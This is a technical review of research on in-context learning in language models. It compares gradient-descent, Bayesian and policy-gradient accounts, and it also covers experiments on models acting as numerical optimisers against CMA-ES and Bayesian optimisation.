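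Dherin and colleagues also trained a single transformer block on linear regression with two input variables. The equivalent weights gave the same loss as the prompt, as the algebra requires. Each further example changed the weights less, which they compare to gradient descent converging. Averaging would also produce shrinking changes, because the hundredth item moves an average less than the tenth. In 100 trials, the error on a new input fell in a broadly similar way whether the examples were in the prompt or used to fine-tune the feedforward matrix. This shows that the block learned from its examples, as it had been trained to do, but not which method it used.

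Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the identity to the architectures of current language models and tested it on Gemma 3 and Falcon. With enough numerical precision, Gemma with altered weights and no prompt produced the same tokens as the original model with its prompt. An equivalent weight change existed even for a prompt with no labelled examples to fit, which asked for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. They state that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

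### Recognising a task instead of fitting one

The main rival account holds that a language model already knows many tasks from its training, and that the examples help it work out which one the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as implicit Bayesian inference. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write it, with a sum in place of their integral, as

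p(y | x) ∝ Σ_c p(y | c) p(x | c) p(c)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and c a possible task. The *prior* p(c) is how likely the model considers the task before seeing the prompt, and p(x | c) is how well the task explains the prompt.

Suppose a model assigns a prior of 90% to ordinary sentiment labels and 10% to reversed ones, and each example fits the reversed labels four times as well. The odds of reversal start at 1 to 9 and quadruple with each example, so its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.31, 0.64 and 0.88 after one, two and three examples. If the starting odds were a hundred times lower, it would take only about 3.3 more examples to reach the same probability, since 4 to the power 3.3 is about 100.

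Tests of this account have given mixed results. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models updated roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and most of their errors came from poor priors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones followed the rule more closely.

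Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a stricter test. A Bayesian forecaster that generates more data from its own predictions learns nothing new, so its forecast should stay the same on average. After seeing 50 coin flips, most of the tested models passed when they generated 25 more, but they failed more often when they generated 100. Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3 deviated clearly on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on a verbal version of the test about symptoms and disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference in these models, but a model that approximates it could also drift over long sequences as small errors build up.

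Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that newer models still generally violated Bayes' rule when they stated their beliefs directly. The models did far better when they could reason in writing and run code, but that improvement reflects explicit calculation rather than what happens in a single forward pass.

### Changing the activations

Bigelow and colleagues edited the activations of a text-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, as well as studying its outputs. They used *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations to push the model towards some behaviour. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and varied the strength of the steering. Their Bayesian model treats steering as a change in the prior and the examples as evidence, so their effects should add in log-odds. Its predictions for steering strengths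 not used in fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's behaviour.

This is good support for the Bayesian description, but gradient descent could produce similar curves. A gradient learner that starts confidently wrong makes large errors, so its log-odds rise steadily at first. As its answers improve, the errors shrink and the log-odds rise more slowly. Under the simple form of Bayes' rule, each independent example of equal strength would add the same amount to the log-odds, but Bigelow and colleagues had to let later examples count for less to fit the data. Steering could also correspond to changing a gradient learner's starting point.

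*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) tested where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct holds information about the task. A simple classifier could identify the task perfectly from the activations at one position in the prompt, but replacing those activations with ones from another task's prompt never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28 layers. Replacing the activations at the output positions of all the examples at once, about 30% of the way through the network, made the model switch in 96% of trials for tasks with compatible answer formats. The average across all 56 pairs of tasks was 16.7%.

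The result is a reason for caution about evidence from readouts, because a quantity that researchers can decode from the activations may have no effect on the answer. It also makes it less likely that the model stores a single set of fitted weights, at least at the positions tested. The dependence on format suggests that much of what the examples supplied was a template for the answer.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models identified attention heads with a causal effect on in-context inference. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) is an early example of similar work on prompts that contain scored attempts.

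### Observations that would separate the accounts

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference sometimes give the same answer. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on the weights, the posterior mean of the weights minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent on that sum converges to the same weights, so predictions after convergence cannot distinguish the two methods. Testing the effect of example order doesn't help much either, because whole-batch gradient descent and Bayesian inference from independent examples both ignore order. The order effects that Shen and colleagues found are therefore evidence against both.

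Other observations would be more useful, especially on tasks where the model chooses between distinct rules.

| Change | Gradient descent on a small hidden model | Bayesian inference over known tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Add an example the model already predicts perfectly | It has no error, so it adds nothing to the gradient | It can still raise the odds of one task over another |
| Use a task that is rare in the training text | Speed depends on how far the hidden weights have to move | The model needs more examples the rarer the task is |
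| Ask many questions after the same examples | One set of fitted weights accounts for all the answers | One set of task probabilities accounts for all the answers |
| Edit the activations | Changing one example's stored error shifts the answers as the update rule predicts | Changing the odds of a task has the same effect as adding or removing evidence |

Bigelow and colleagues' steering experiment tests the Bayesian prediction in the last row. To test gradient descent in the same way, researchers would first have to find an error signal for each example in a text-trained model, then change one of those signals without changing the example's text. Swapping the activations of a whole task, as in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, wouldn't isolate the effect of the errors, because it changes the apparent task and any stored errors together.

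## Do language models weigh past attempts by their scores?

A labelled example shows a model the right output. If the model predicts 3 and the label is 4, the error of +1 gives the size and direction of the correction. A scored attempt carries less information. A model told that an instruction scored 61 learns roughly how good the instruction was, but not what a better one would look like. It can find a direction for improvement only by comparing several attempts.

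The constructions in the previous sections work from errors on labels, so they don't apply directly to a history of tried points and their scores. In July 2026, Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin suggested in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* that attention adds up past outputs weighted by their scores, much as a standard algorithm for learning from rewards does. They proposed this mechanism partly to explain why methods like OPRO work.

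### The REINFORCE rule

That algorithm is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for networks that choose their outputs at random. The network draws an output y, receives a score r and changes each weight w by

Δw = α (r − b) × (slope of log p(y) with respect to w)

where α is the learning rate and p(y) is the probability the network gave to y. The *baseline* b is a reference score, often an average of earlier ones. An output that scores above the baseline becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

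Suppose a network chooses between output A, which scores 1, and output B, which scores 3. Let B's probability be p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), currently 0.5. The slope of the drawn output's log-probability with respect to w is then 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. With a baseline of 2 and learning rate α, drawing B changes w by α × 1 × 0.5, and drawing A changes it by α × (−1) × (−0.5). Either way, w rises by 0.5α and B becomes more likely. Without a baseline, the changes would be +1.5α for B and −0.5α for A, which have the same average but vary more.

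Williams proved that when every weight has the same α, the average update equals α times the gradient of the expected score. Researchers call this gradient a *policy gradient*, since a policy is a rule for choosing outputs at random. It measures how the expected score changes as the probabilities change, whereas the gradient in a gradient-like step measures how the score changes as the tried point moves.

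### An attention layer that weighs outputs by score

Kaneko and Baldwin put each attempt into one token (y, r), where y is now a vector that represents the output and r is its score. They choose the key and query matrices so that only the score survives, and give the query token a score of 1. The match score for attempt i is then exactly rᵢ. The value matrix keeps only the output. With N attempts and a scale of η/N, linear self-attention changes the activation h at the query position to

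h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

In von Oswald and colleagues' layer, the match scores compared inputs and the values carried labels. Here the scores themselves set the weights.

To compare this sum with REINFORCE, Kaneko and Baldwin apply REINFORCE to h instead of to the network's weights. They assume a simplified output layer in which the probability of an output is proportional to exp(h·y). The gradient of log p(yᵢ) is then yᵢ − ȳ, where ȳ is the average output vector under the model's current probabilities. Using the mean score r̄ as the baseline, the REINFORCE update is

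(η/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) = (η/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)yᵢ

The ȳ drops out because the centred scores, rᵢ − r̄, add up to zero. The attention layer computes the right-hand side if its tokens hold centred scores.

The match is therefore exact only with linear attention, centred scores and this simplified output layer. Real models use softmax attention, and the prompts in the experiments showed raw scores, so earlier layers would have to subtract the mean. Kaneko and Baldwin call the general case a structural analogy. They also prove a limit on how far one such update can shift the model's output probabilities. That proof uses only the size of the update, so it would also hold for a layer that used random numbers in place of the scores.

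The construction shows that suitable weights exist. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* that training can find a related rule. They trained a single linear attention layer to imitate an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions. For each action, the algorithm adds up (r − λ) over all the times it tried that action, where λ is a fixed baseline, and it favours actions with high totals. Under certain assumptions about the training data, the best weights reproduce the algorithm exactly, and in a test with ten actions the layer's probabilities soon matched the algorithm's almost perfectly. But the layer was trained only on this algorithm's choices, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that language models follow any specific algorithm.

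### The three tried points again

The three-point history from the first section illustrates how these weightings would affect a numerical proposal. Multiplying its values by −1, so that higher is better, gives scores of −10, −5 and −2 at x = 0, 1 and 2. Here x itself stands for the output vector.

| Weights | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | (0 × (−10) + 1 × (−5) + 2 × (−2)) / 3 | −3 times the rate |
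| Centred scores (−4.33, 0.67, 3.67) | (0 × (−4.33) + 1 × 0.67 + 2 × 3.67) / 3 | +2.67 times the rate |
| Softmax at temperature 1 (0.0003, 0.047, 0.952) | 0 × 0.0003 + 1 × 0.047 + 2 × 0.952 | Average of 1.95 |

Raw scores move the proposal the wrong way. Adding 12 to every score would reverse the direction without changing which points are better, so the method must centre the scores.

Centred scores move the current point in the right direction and can move it past the best tried point. Starting from 2, a rate of 0.1 gives 2.27, close to the gradient-like step to 2.3 in the first section. A rate of 0.375 would reach the minimum at 3, while a rate of 1 would overshoot to 4.67, where the function is worse than at 2.

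This update is gradient-like. It equals the slope of the best-fitting line through the scores, 4, multiplied by the variance of the tried points, 2/3, which gives about 2.67. With several variables, the update is the fitted slope multiplied by the covariance matrix of the tried points. If all the points lie on one line, the step follows that line, so a model would get stuck as OPRO's runs sometimes did.

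The softmax average is a mixture of tried points with positive weights, so it can't exceed the largest of them, 2. Kaneko and Baldwin's layer adds this average to the existing activation, which draws the model towards good outputs but doesn't push it away from bad ones. A second head could add that push, as in He and colleagues' regression models. Subtracting the plain average, 1, from the softmax average, 1.95, would leave a move of +0.95.

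In a real language model, x would be text. The vector for "3" is not three times the vector for "1", so a weighted sum of output vectors need not correspond to a weighted sum of numbers.

### Do probabilities follow the scores?

Kaneko and Baldwin tested five open models on tasks that included prompt optimisation for DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each prompt, they sampled eight outputs from the model, scored them, and listed them with their scores from lowest to highest. They then asked the model for an output with a higher score.

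They measured how much this list changed the log-probability of each of the eight outputs, then computed the rank correlation between those changes and the scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | DROP | GSM8K | DROP, shuffled scores | GSM8K, shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
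| Llama3-8B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Olmo3-32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.71 | 0.74 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The larger Llama and Olmo models had correlations 0.12 or 0.13 higher than the smaller ones in the same family.

When the researchers shuffled the scores among the outputs, the correlation vanished. They take this as evidence that the models use the scores. This inference holds if they measured the correlation after shuffling against the true scores, but they do not say whether they did. A model that followed the shuffled scores would still correlate with those scores, but no longer with the true ones. If the models had instead recognised good outputs from their content, the correlation with the true scores would have survived.

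Because the list is sorted, the best outputs always come last, so the model might simply favor recent text. The shuffling result also rules this out if the outputs stayed in place, but not if the researchers re-sorted the list by the shuffled scores. In a further control on DROP, the average correlation was 0.63 with decimal scores and 0.06 with no scores. If the list without scores was still sorted, position alone can't explain the effect. The format of the scores mattered less, with correlations of 0.61 for percentages and 0.52 for numbers written in words.

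The change in each output's probability also shrank roughly as 1/N when the researchers varied the number of outputs, N, from 2 to 32. The construction predicts this, but most rules that average over the examples would too.

### Heads that track the score

If attention weighs outputs by their scores, higher-scoring outputs should receive more attention. Kaneko and Baldwin measured the rank correlation between an output's score and the attention it received, but they report it only for all their tasks together. Averaged over all layers and heads, the correlation ranged from 0.29 in Qwen3-4B to 0.43 in Llama3-70B. In the single layer where it was strongest, usually late in the network, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.71.

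They also looked for individual heads whose match scores followed the displayed scores. Between 4% and 5% of the heads they examined had a correlation above 0.6, including 12 of 256 in Llama3-8B. Shuffling the scores reduced these heads' average correlation to 0.03. In a regression on score, position and similarity to the query, score usually had the largest coefficient in these heads. The regression is weaker evidence than the shuffling, because score and position rise together in a sorted list, which makes their effects hard to separate.

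The best evidence comes from changing the heads' output. Multiplying it by 1.5 raised the correlation between score and probability change by 15 to 23%, depending on the model, and halving it lowered the correlation by 31 to 42%. The same changes to random heads from similar layers changed the correlation by less than 5%. These heads therefore help make probabilities follow scores, but the experiment doesn't show that they compute the weighted sum in the construction. A head that picked out the highest number and copied the text beside it could produce the same results.

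In another intervention, the researchers set the activations at the score tokens to zero, one layer at a time. This had little effect in early layers and the largest effect in the late layers where attention followed the scores most closely. The small effect in early layers makes more sense if the researchers removed only what each layer added, because erasing the whole activation would have left later layers with almost no record of the score.

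*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini et al., 2025) reports a similar result for Qwen3-32B on a creative writing task. In the last 32 layers, attention to past responses correlated significantly with their scores in 597 of 2,048 heads (29%), compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some of these heads attended more to low-scoring responses. A policy gradient with a baseline also uses low-scoring attempts, but attending to a failure doesn't mean the model moves away from it.

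### A comparison with real REINFORCE updates

Kaneko and Baldwin also compared the prompt's effect with that of fine-tuning. They took one REINFORCE step on the model's weights, using the same eight outputs and scores, and recorded how the outputs' log-probabilities changed. The cosine similarity between these changes and those caused by the prompt was above 0.45 for every model and task. Averaged over models and tasks, it was 0.44, 0.55 and 0.53 at three learning rates, each ten times the last.

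These cosines show less agreement than they seem to. Suppose the prompt raises the log-probabilities of two outputs by 3 and 1, while fine-tuning raises them by 1 and 3. The two methods rank the outputs in opposite orders, yet the cosine is 0.6 because both methods raise both outputs. Showing a model some text generally makes that text more likely, and so does REINFORCE with positive scores and no baseline. Subtracting each method's average change before computing the cosine would have removed this shared part. A comparison with fine-tuning that ignored the scores would also have helped, much as a comparison with an untrained model helped Deutch and colleagues check earlier claims about gradient descent.

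### How much a score matters

A rank correlation shows whether changes in log-probability follow the order of the scores, but not how much the scores affect those changes. If a prompt raised the log-probabilities of three outputs by 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, in the order of their scores, the correlation would be 1, even though almost all of the increase would come from showing the outputs in the prompt rather than from their scores.

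Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, measured the effect of showing a model an attempt separately from the effect of the attempt's score. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten of its own attempts at a programming problem, scored by the share of tests each program passed. Including the worst attempt without scores raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token. Adding true scores lowered this effect to 0.360, and reversing that attempt's own score raised it to 0.474. Both changes were therefore at most 0.058, or about 14% of the effect without scores. The changes went in the direction REINFORCE predicts. With true scores, the model reproduced its best attempt in 3.0% of answers instead of 1.8%, and its worst in 2.5% instead of 3.1%.

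Position mattered more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its share from 3.0% to 13.2%, while moving the worst attempt there raised its share only from 2.5% to 3.2%. Both OPRO and Kaneko and Baldwin put the best attempt last, which combines a high score with the most favourable position.

The two studies had conflicting results on whether scores help models improve. On DROP, Kaneko and Baldwin found an average gain of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten rounds with decimal scores, but only 0.02 without scores. Kwon and colleagues found that models improved about as much when the scores were random or missing, and nearly as much when they were reversed. They tested six small and mid-sized models on two sets of programming problems, with the same five attempts in the prompt each time. True scores beat all three alternatives (random scores, reversed scores and no past attempts)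 in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. However, ties did not count as wins, and in 213 combinations the attempts brought no improvement.

The difference may come from the tasks, because a model can often find the bug in a failed program without knowing how many tests it failed, whereas the quality of a prompt is harder to judge from its text. Kwon and colleagues' averages also don't rule out a modest benefit from scores. On one of the programming sets, the estimated advantage of true scores over no scores was 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.130.

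### From repeating good outputs to finding better ones

Kaneko and Baldwin's correlations concern outputs already in the prompt, so they don't show whether a model can use scores to propose something new, as an optimiser must. A model could follow the scores perfectly while only repeating its best attempt. Their ten-round runs don't rule this out, because they measure improvement from the model's first answers, and repeating the best of eight attempts would usually beat the average first answer too.

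Song and colleagues made a harder comparison, using a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. After 50 rounds with a history of scored attempts, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and the best was kept. In another test, models had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after their training. With the history, scores for overlap with the real text kept rising over 200 rounds, while the best score from independent attempts soon levelled off. This suggests that scores can guide a model to outputs it would not otherwise find. But making random changes and keeping the good ones could also produce such a rise, so the result doesn't show that the model follows a policy gradient.

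None of these experiments tests for a Newton-style step, and the score-weighted sum contains no estimate of curvature. In the altered history from the first section, the middle score becomes −5.5 and the Newton-style proposal jumps to 5. The centred update remains exactly 2.67 times the rate, because the middle point lies at the average position and so has no effect on the sum. The softmax average only moves from 1.95 to 1.97. If a model's proposals jumped as far as the Newton-style one, it would have to be doing more than summing its past attempts weighted by score.

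## How do newer models search when they see only points and values?

Redko and colleagues gave three newer models a history of numerical points and their losses (scores where lower is better), asked for the next point and recorded every proposal. The models improved steadily, usually by moving a short way from the best point so far. They beat the CMA-ES optimizer on one set of problems, roughly tied with it on another and lost on two. Their reasoning often mentioned gradients, but the results don't show that the models estimated any.

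### Four sets of hidden problems

The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two from DeepSeek, V3.2 with 685 billion parameters and V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. They had 50 trials on each problem. The prompt contained the search bounds, the trial number, the best loss so far, the whole history and an instruction to propose a new point that would minimise the loss, but never the formula. Two prompts gave slightly more information. One described the task as setting the parameters k and b of a physical system, and the other named the benchmark.

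The first set had 100 synthetic functions of two variables. Each loss was |F(x, y)|, where F was a random mixture of powers and sine waves. Because of the absolute value, the loss is zero along a whole curve wherever F changes sign, which makes these functions easier to minimize than Redko and colleagues suggest when they describe them as having many local minima. For example, |x + y − 1| is zero along one diagonal of the unit square, so any straight path that crosses the diagonal passes through a point with zero loss.

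The second set had 100 problems based on five physical systems, including a spring, a pendulum and an electrical circuit. Hidden values of k and b produced a curve, measured at 20 points in time, and the loss was the root-mean-square difference between that curve and the one produced by the model's guess. The researchers added the same disturbance to both curves, so it cancels. The last two sets came from BBOB, a standard benchmark for black-box optimisers, with 48 problems in two variables and 48 in five.

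### Wins and losses against CMA-ES

CMA-ES had the same 50 trials. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Task set | Problems won, models to CMA-ES | Trial that gave the models' best point |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 82 to 18 | 40.1 |
| Physical systems | 40 to 60 | 46.0 |
| BBOB, two variables | 26 to 22 | 39.1 |
| BBOB, five variables | 13 to 35 | 43.4 |

The last column shows that the models used their trials to improve. With random guessing, the best of 50 points is equally likely to come at any trial, so its average position is 25.5. The models found their best points much later, so later proposals tended to be better. This supports the weakest of the three claims in the first section, that proposals improve as the history grows.

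The score of 26 to 22 could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences are larger. Redko and colleagues explain them by the shape of the problems. On the synthetic functions, a search that goes downhill into any nearby basin does well, while the physical problems have isolated minima that take exploration to find.

That explanation doesn't fit all the physical problems. The spring's curve is a straight line, kt + b, so the squared loss is an exact quadratic in k and b, as in OPRO's line-fitting task. It has a single minimum that every downhill path leads towards. Redko and colleagues report only combined results for the physical problems, so the models may have won most of the 20 spring problems and lost most of the others. Separate results for each system would show whether the models fail only at exploring or also at descending.

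The five-variable result is the clearest defeat, and CMA-ES was not at its best there. With the default batch of eight points that Hansen's tutorial gives for five variables, CMA-ES can update its distribution only about six times in 50 trials.

More trials did not help the models catch up with CMA-ES. Redko and colleagues extended the five-variable runs to 75 and 100 trials for two of the models. Out of 48 problems, gpt-oss-120b beat CMA-ES on 11 after 50 trials, 9 after 75 and 9 after 100. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat it on 12, then 8, then 5. Even 50 trials give more than twice the 21 points needed to fit a full quadratic in five variables, but the models did not spread those points well.

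### Narrow, nearly straight paths

*Greedy search* keeps trying points close to the best one found so far. Redko and colleagues call the models greedy, based partly on two measures of the search path.

*Coverage* measures how widely a run has searched. It is the area of a circle, centered on the average position of the tried points and just large enough to reach the farthest one, divided by the area of the search region. With five variables, a five-dimensional ball replaces the circle.

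The second measure is the straightness of the path:

L = (distance from first point to last) / (total length of all the moves)

A straight line scores 1. A random walk of 50 points scores about 0.14, because most of its moves cancel out.

| Task set | Coverage, models | Coverage, CMA-ES | Straightness, models | Straightness, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 35% | 45% | 0.62 | 0.16 |
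| Physical systems | 22% | 71% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| BBOB, two variables | 26% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| BBOB, five variables | 20% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.11 |

On average, the models searched a smaller region than CMA-ES and followed a much straighter path through it. In the plotted examples, models that moved this way either converged quickly or kept going in a poor direction.

One exception was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which covered 71% of the area on the synthetic functions, more than CMA-ES, and had its best result there, 89 wins to 11. But wide coverage isn't an advantage in itself. Redko and colleagues also wrapped the models in a tree search that pushed them to explore. On the synthetic functions, it covered 96% of the area but lost to the plain models on 87 of 100 problems. The researchers attributed this partly to their choice of settings.

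Coverage is also hard to compare across different numbers of variables, because the volume of a five-dimensional ball grows with the fifth power of its radius. On the physical problems, the gap between 22% and 71% corresponds to a circle about 1.8 times as wide, while with five variables, the gap between 20% and 41% corresponds to a ball only about 16% wider. Comparing the percentages directly therefore makes the models' searches in five dimensions look more confined than they were.

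The straightness score is weak in a different way, because large moves dominate it. Suppose a model makes one move of 0.5 and then 48 moves of 0.005 back and forth. The first move accounts for 0.5 of a total length of 0.74, so the path scores 0.68, the same as the models' average on the physical problems. A score like this can come from steady movement in one direction or from one large jump followed by small adjustments.

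A straight path also doesn't identify the update rule. In the narrow valley from the first section, Newton's method goes directly to the minimum and scores 1. Gradient descent with very small steps drops to the valley floor and follows it to the minimum, but still scores about 0.9. A model that only continued a numerical pattern, such as (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3), would also score 1.

### Ten random points, then five proposals

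In the main runs, the model chose the points in its own history, so a cluster might reflect an early habit more than a response to the scores. To avoid this problem, Redko and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they evaluated ten random points in the unit square on a "sphere" function, which is shaped like a round bowl. They gave this history to each model and asked for five more points, using both the ordinary prompt and one that ended "Optimize like Bayesian optimization!"

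In all six combinations of model and prompt, the next proposal was close to the best of the ten points rather than the most recent one. Later proposals moved towards the minimum in short steps. Asking the models to use Bayesian optimisation, which would sometimes try distant and uncertain regions, made no visible difference.

The models therefore used the scores at least to pick out the best point, which takes very little calculation. The history didn't mark that point, but the prompt stated the best loss so far, so a model only had to find the row with the same number. The prompt also banned repeats, and the simplest way to stay near a good point without repeating it is to change its digits slightly.

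The round bowl makes this experiment a fair test of Newton's method in one respect. Gradient and Newton steps point the same way there, but a Newton step also has the right length, and ten random points are more than enough to calculate it. If the model even guessed that the function was (x − a)² + (y − b)², three points would do. For example, the values 0.45 at (0, 0), 0.85 at (1, 0) and 0.25 at (0, 1) give

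a = (1 + 0.45 − 0.85)/2 = 0.3 and b = (1 + 0.45 − 0.25)/2 = 0.6

An accurate Newton-style optimiser would have proposed the minimum at the eleventh trial. These models took short steps from the best point instead, which is evidence that they were not making accurate Newton-style updates, at least when they answered in this format.

### Talk of gradients

Redko and colleagues also printed an excerpt from the models' reasoning for each of the six combinations, and all six mention a gradient. They conclude that the models try to mimic a gradient strategy to justify each proposal. With the Bayesian prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote "Could try gradient-like: maybe lower both slightly?", while DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggested a nearby point to "obtain a more accurate estimate of the local gradient".

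None of the six excerpts contains a calculated slope. gpt-oss-120b wrote about lowering both coordinates, which is a direction, but it phrased this as a question and didn't connect it to any difference between losses. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that it would refine the gradient with "maybe (0.57,0.46) or (0.59,0.48)". If the best point was midway between these, at (0.58, 0.47), the two candidates lie in opposite directions from it. On a smooth function, if a short step one way goes downhill, the same step the other way goes uphill, so an estimate of the slope would have given the model a reason to prefer one of them.

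The researchers suggest that a model with no knowledge of the function falls back on what it knows about optimisation. Textbooks and code often mention gradient descent, so a model might naturally use the term for any small adjustment. It could also respond to slopes in its activations without mentioning them. The model's wording is therefore poor evidence of what it computes.

### Short steps without a direction

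A gradient-like step needs a direction, but closeness to the best point tried so far measures only distance. On a smooth function, about half the points on a small circle around that point are better than it, so random nudges could produce the same steady progress.

In the three-point example, the function is 10, 5 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The table shows how each rule's proposal changes when these values change, which would distinguish the possibilities.

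| Values in the history | Nudge of 0.1 | Gradient-like step, rate 0.1 | Newton-style step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 10, 5.5, 2 | 2.1 | 2.35 | 5 |
| 100, 50, 20 | 2.1 | 5 | 3 |

In the last row, multiplying every value by ten makes the slope ten times steeper, so a gradient-like step at a fixed rate goes ten times as far. The Newton-style step doesn't change because the curvature grows by the same factor. A nudge ignores the sizes of the values altogether. (A model might also shrink its rate to suit larger numbers, so a fixed step length in the last row would not rule out a gradient.)

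Redko and colleagues' observations fit the first column best. The proposals stayed near the best point, as small nudges to it would, and the excerpts contain the phrases "slight variations" and "slight perturbations". But gradient-like steps with a small learning rate would look much the same over five trials. The experiment never changed the losses while keeping the points fixed, so its results can't distinguish nudges from gradient-like steps.

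The lengths and directions of the five steps could also help distinguish gradient descent from nudges of a fixed size. In a round bowl with curvature 2, gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the minimum at each step. Starting 0.2 away, it would move 0.04, then 0.032, then about 0.026, always straight towards the minimum, with about a third of the original distance left after five steps. Fixed-size nudges would not shrink this way or keep pointing at the minimum. Redko and colleagues plotted the proposals but didn't compare their lengths or directions with such predictions.

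### The same habit in other models

Earlier models already differed in how greedily they searched. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the 16 best points found so far on a two-variable sphere function, sent the same prompt 1,000 times and plotted the answers. They did the same with a second set of 16 points. Repeating the prompt shows the range of points a model might propose, rather than the single point seen in one run.

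GPT-4's proposals clustered around the good points on the list. Gemini spread its proposals more evenly, though it also favoured areas near good points. GPT-3.5 produced grid-like patterns, with many proposals in one corner and along a diagonal. Huang and colleagues regard these patterns as artefacts, not as a response to the scores. Reordering the listed points could also change the models' behaviour substantially, especially for GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

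GPT-4 also sometimes favoured (0, 0), the guess Nie and colleagues had noticed. If the bowl had its usual minimum there, a Newton step would have led to exactly the same point. But in a separate test, GPT-4 could miss the minimum after even a small shift, so a tendency to guess the origin is the likelier explanation.

Much stronger models can also do badly when the prompt contains only the history. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) tested three Anthropic models, the most capable being Claude Opus 5, on five textbook functions disguised by reordering, flipping and stretching the axes and rescaling the values. Each run had 120 evaluations after a few starting points. The table shows the gap between the best value found and the true optimum, averaged over five runs, when the model proposed one point at a time.

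| Disguised function | Variables | Bayesian optimisation | Opus 5, history only | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 0.0012 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Hartmann-3 | 3 | 0.0004 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Hartmann-6 | 6 | 0.075 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Ackley | 5 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| Rastrigin | 5 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 39.4 |

Opus 5 lost to Bayesian optimisation on all five functions, although the difference on Rastrigin was well within the margin of error. On Hartmann-3, its average was worse than that of random search. Greedy search can do worse than random search if it settles in the wrong basin, because random search keeps sampling the rest of the space. The average has a standard error of 0.55, so one or two stuck runs out of five could explain it. Greedy search is a plausible cause but not an established one, because Hu and colleagues did not publish path measures like those of Redko and colleagues.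 The result also depended on the format, since Opus 5 beat Bayesian optimisation on all five functions when its earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation.

Local search can also be a strength. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 15 models to generate new candidates in an evolutionary search. The tasks were to improve travelling-salesman routes, prompts, equations and packing rules, so the models had far more to work with than points and values. The most successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region. Weaker models moved around the search space more, occasionally made a large gain, and then stagnated. How often a run improved on its best result explained about twice as much of the variation in final performance as the model's ability to solve the task without any search. The novelty of the proposals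 explained almost none of the variation.

In that experiment, a program chose which earlier solutions to show the model, always from the best fifth, and this selection itself kept the search local. Still, the finding makes greedy search look less like a defect of weak models. Redko and colleagues' models may have lost on the physical problems because they refined the wrong region, and won on the synthetic functions because refining almost any region would have worked.

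### Comparing proposals with a rule

The study that comes closest to directly comparing models' proposals with a rule concerns Bayesian optimisation rather than gradients. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) asked five open-weight models, with written reasoning disabled, to find the best material in a list, one measurement at a time.

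The models used the results of their earlier picks. In one task with 921 alloys, Gemma 4 31B found the best one after 31 picks on average, compared with 462 for random picks and 8 for Bayesian optimisation. When the prompt replaced element names with x₁, x₂ and so on and didn't mention materials, the models still beat random picks in nine of ten comparisons on a steel dataset.

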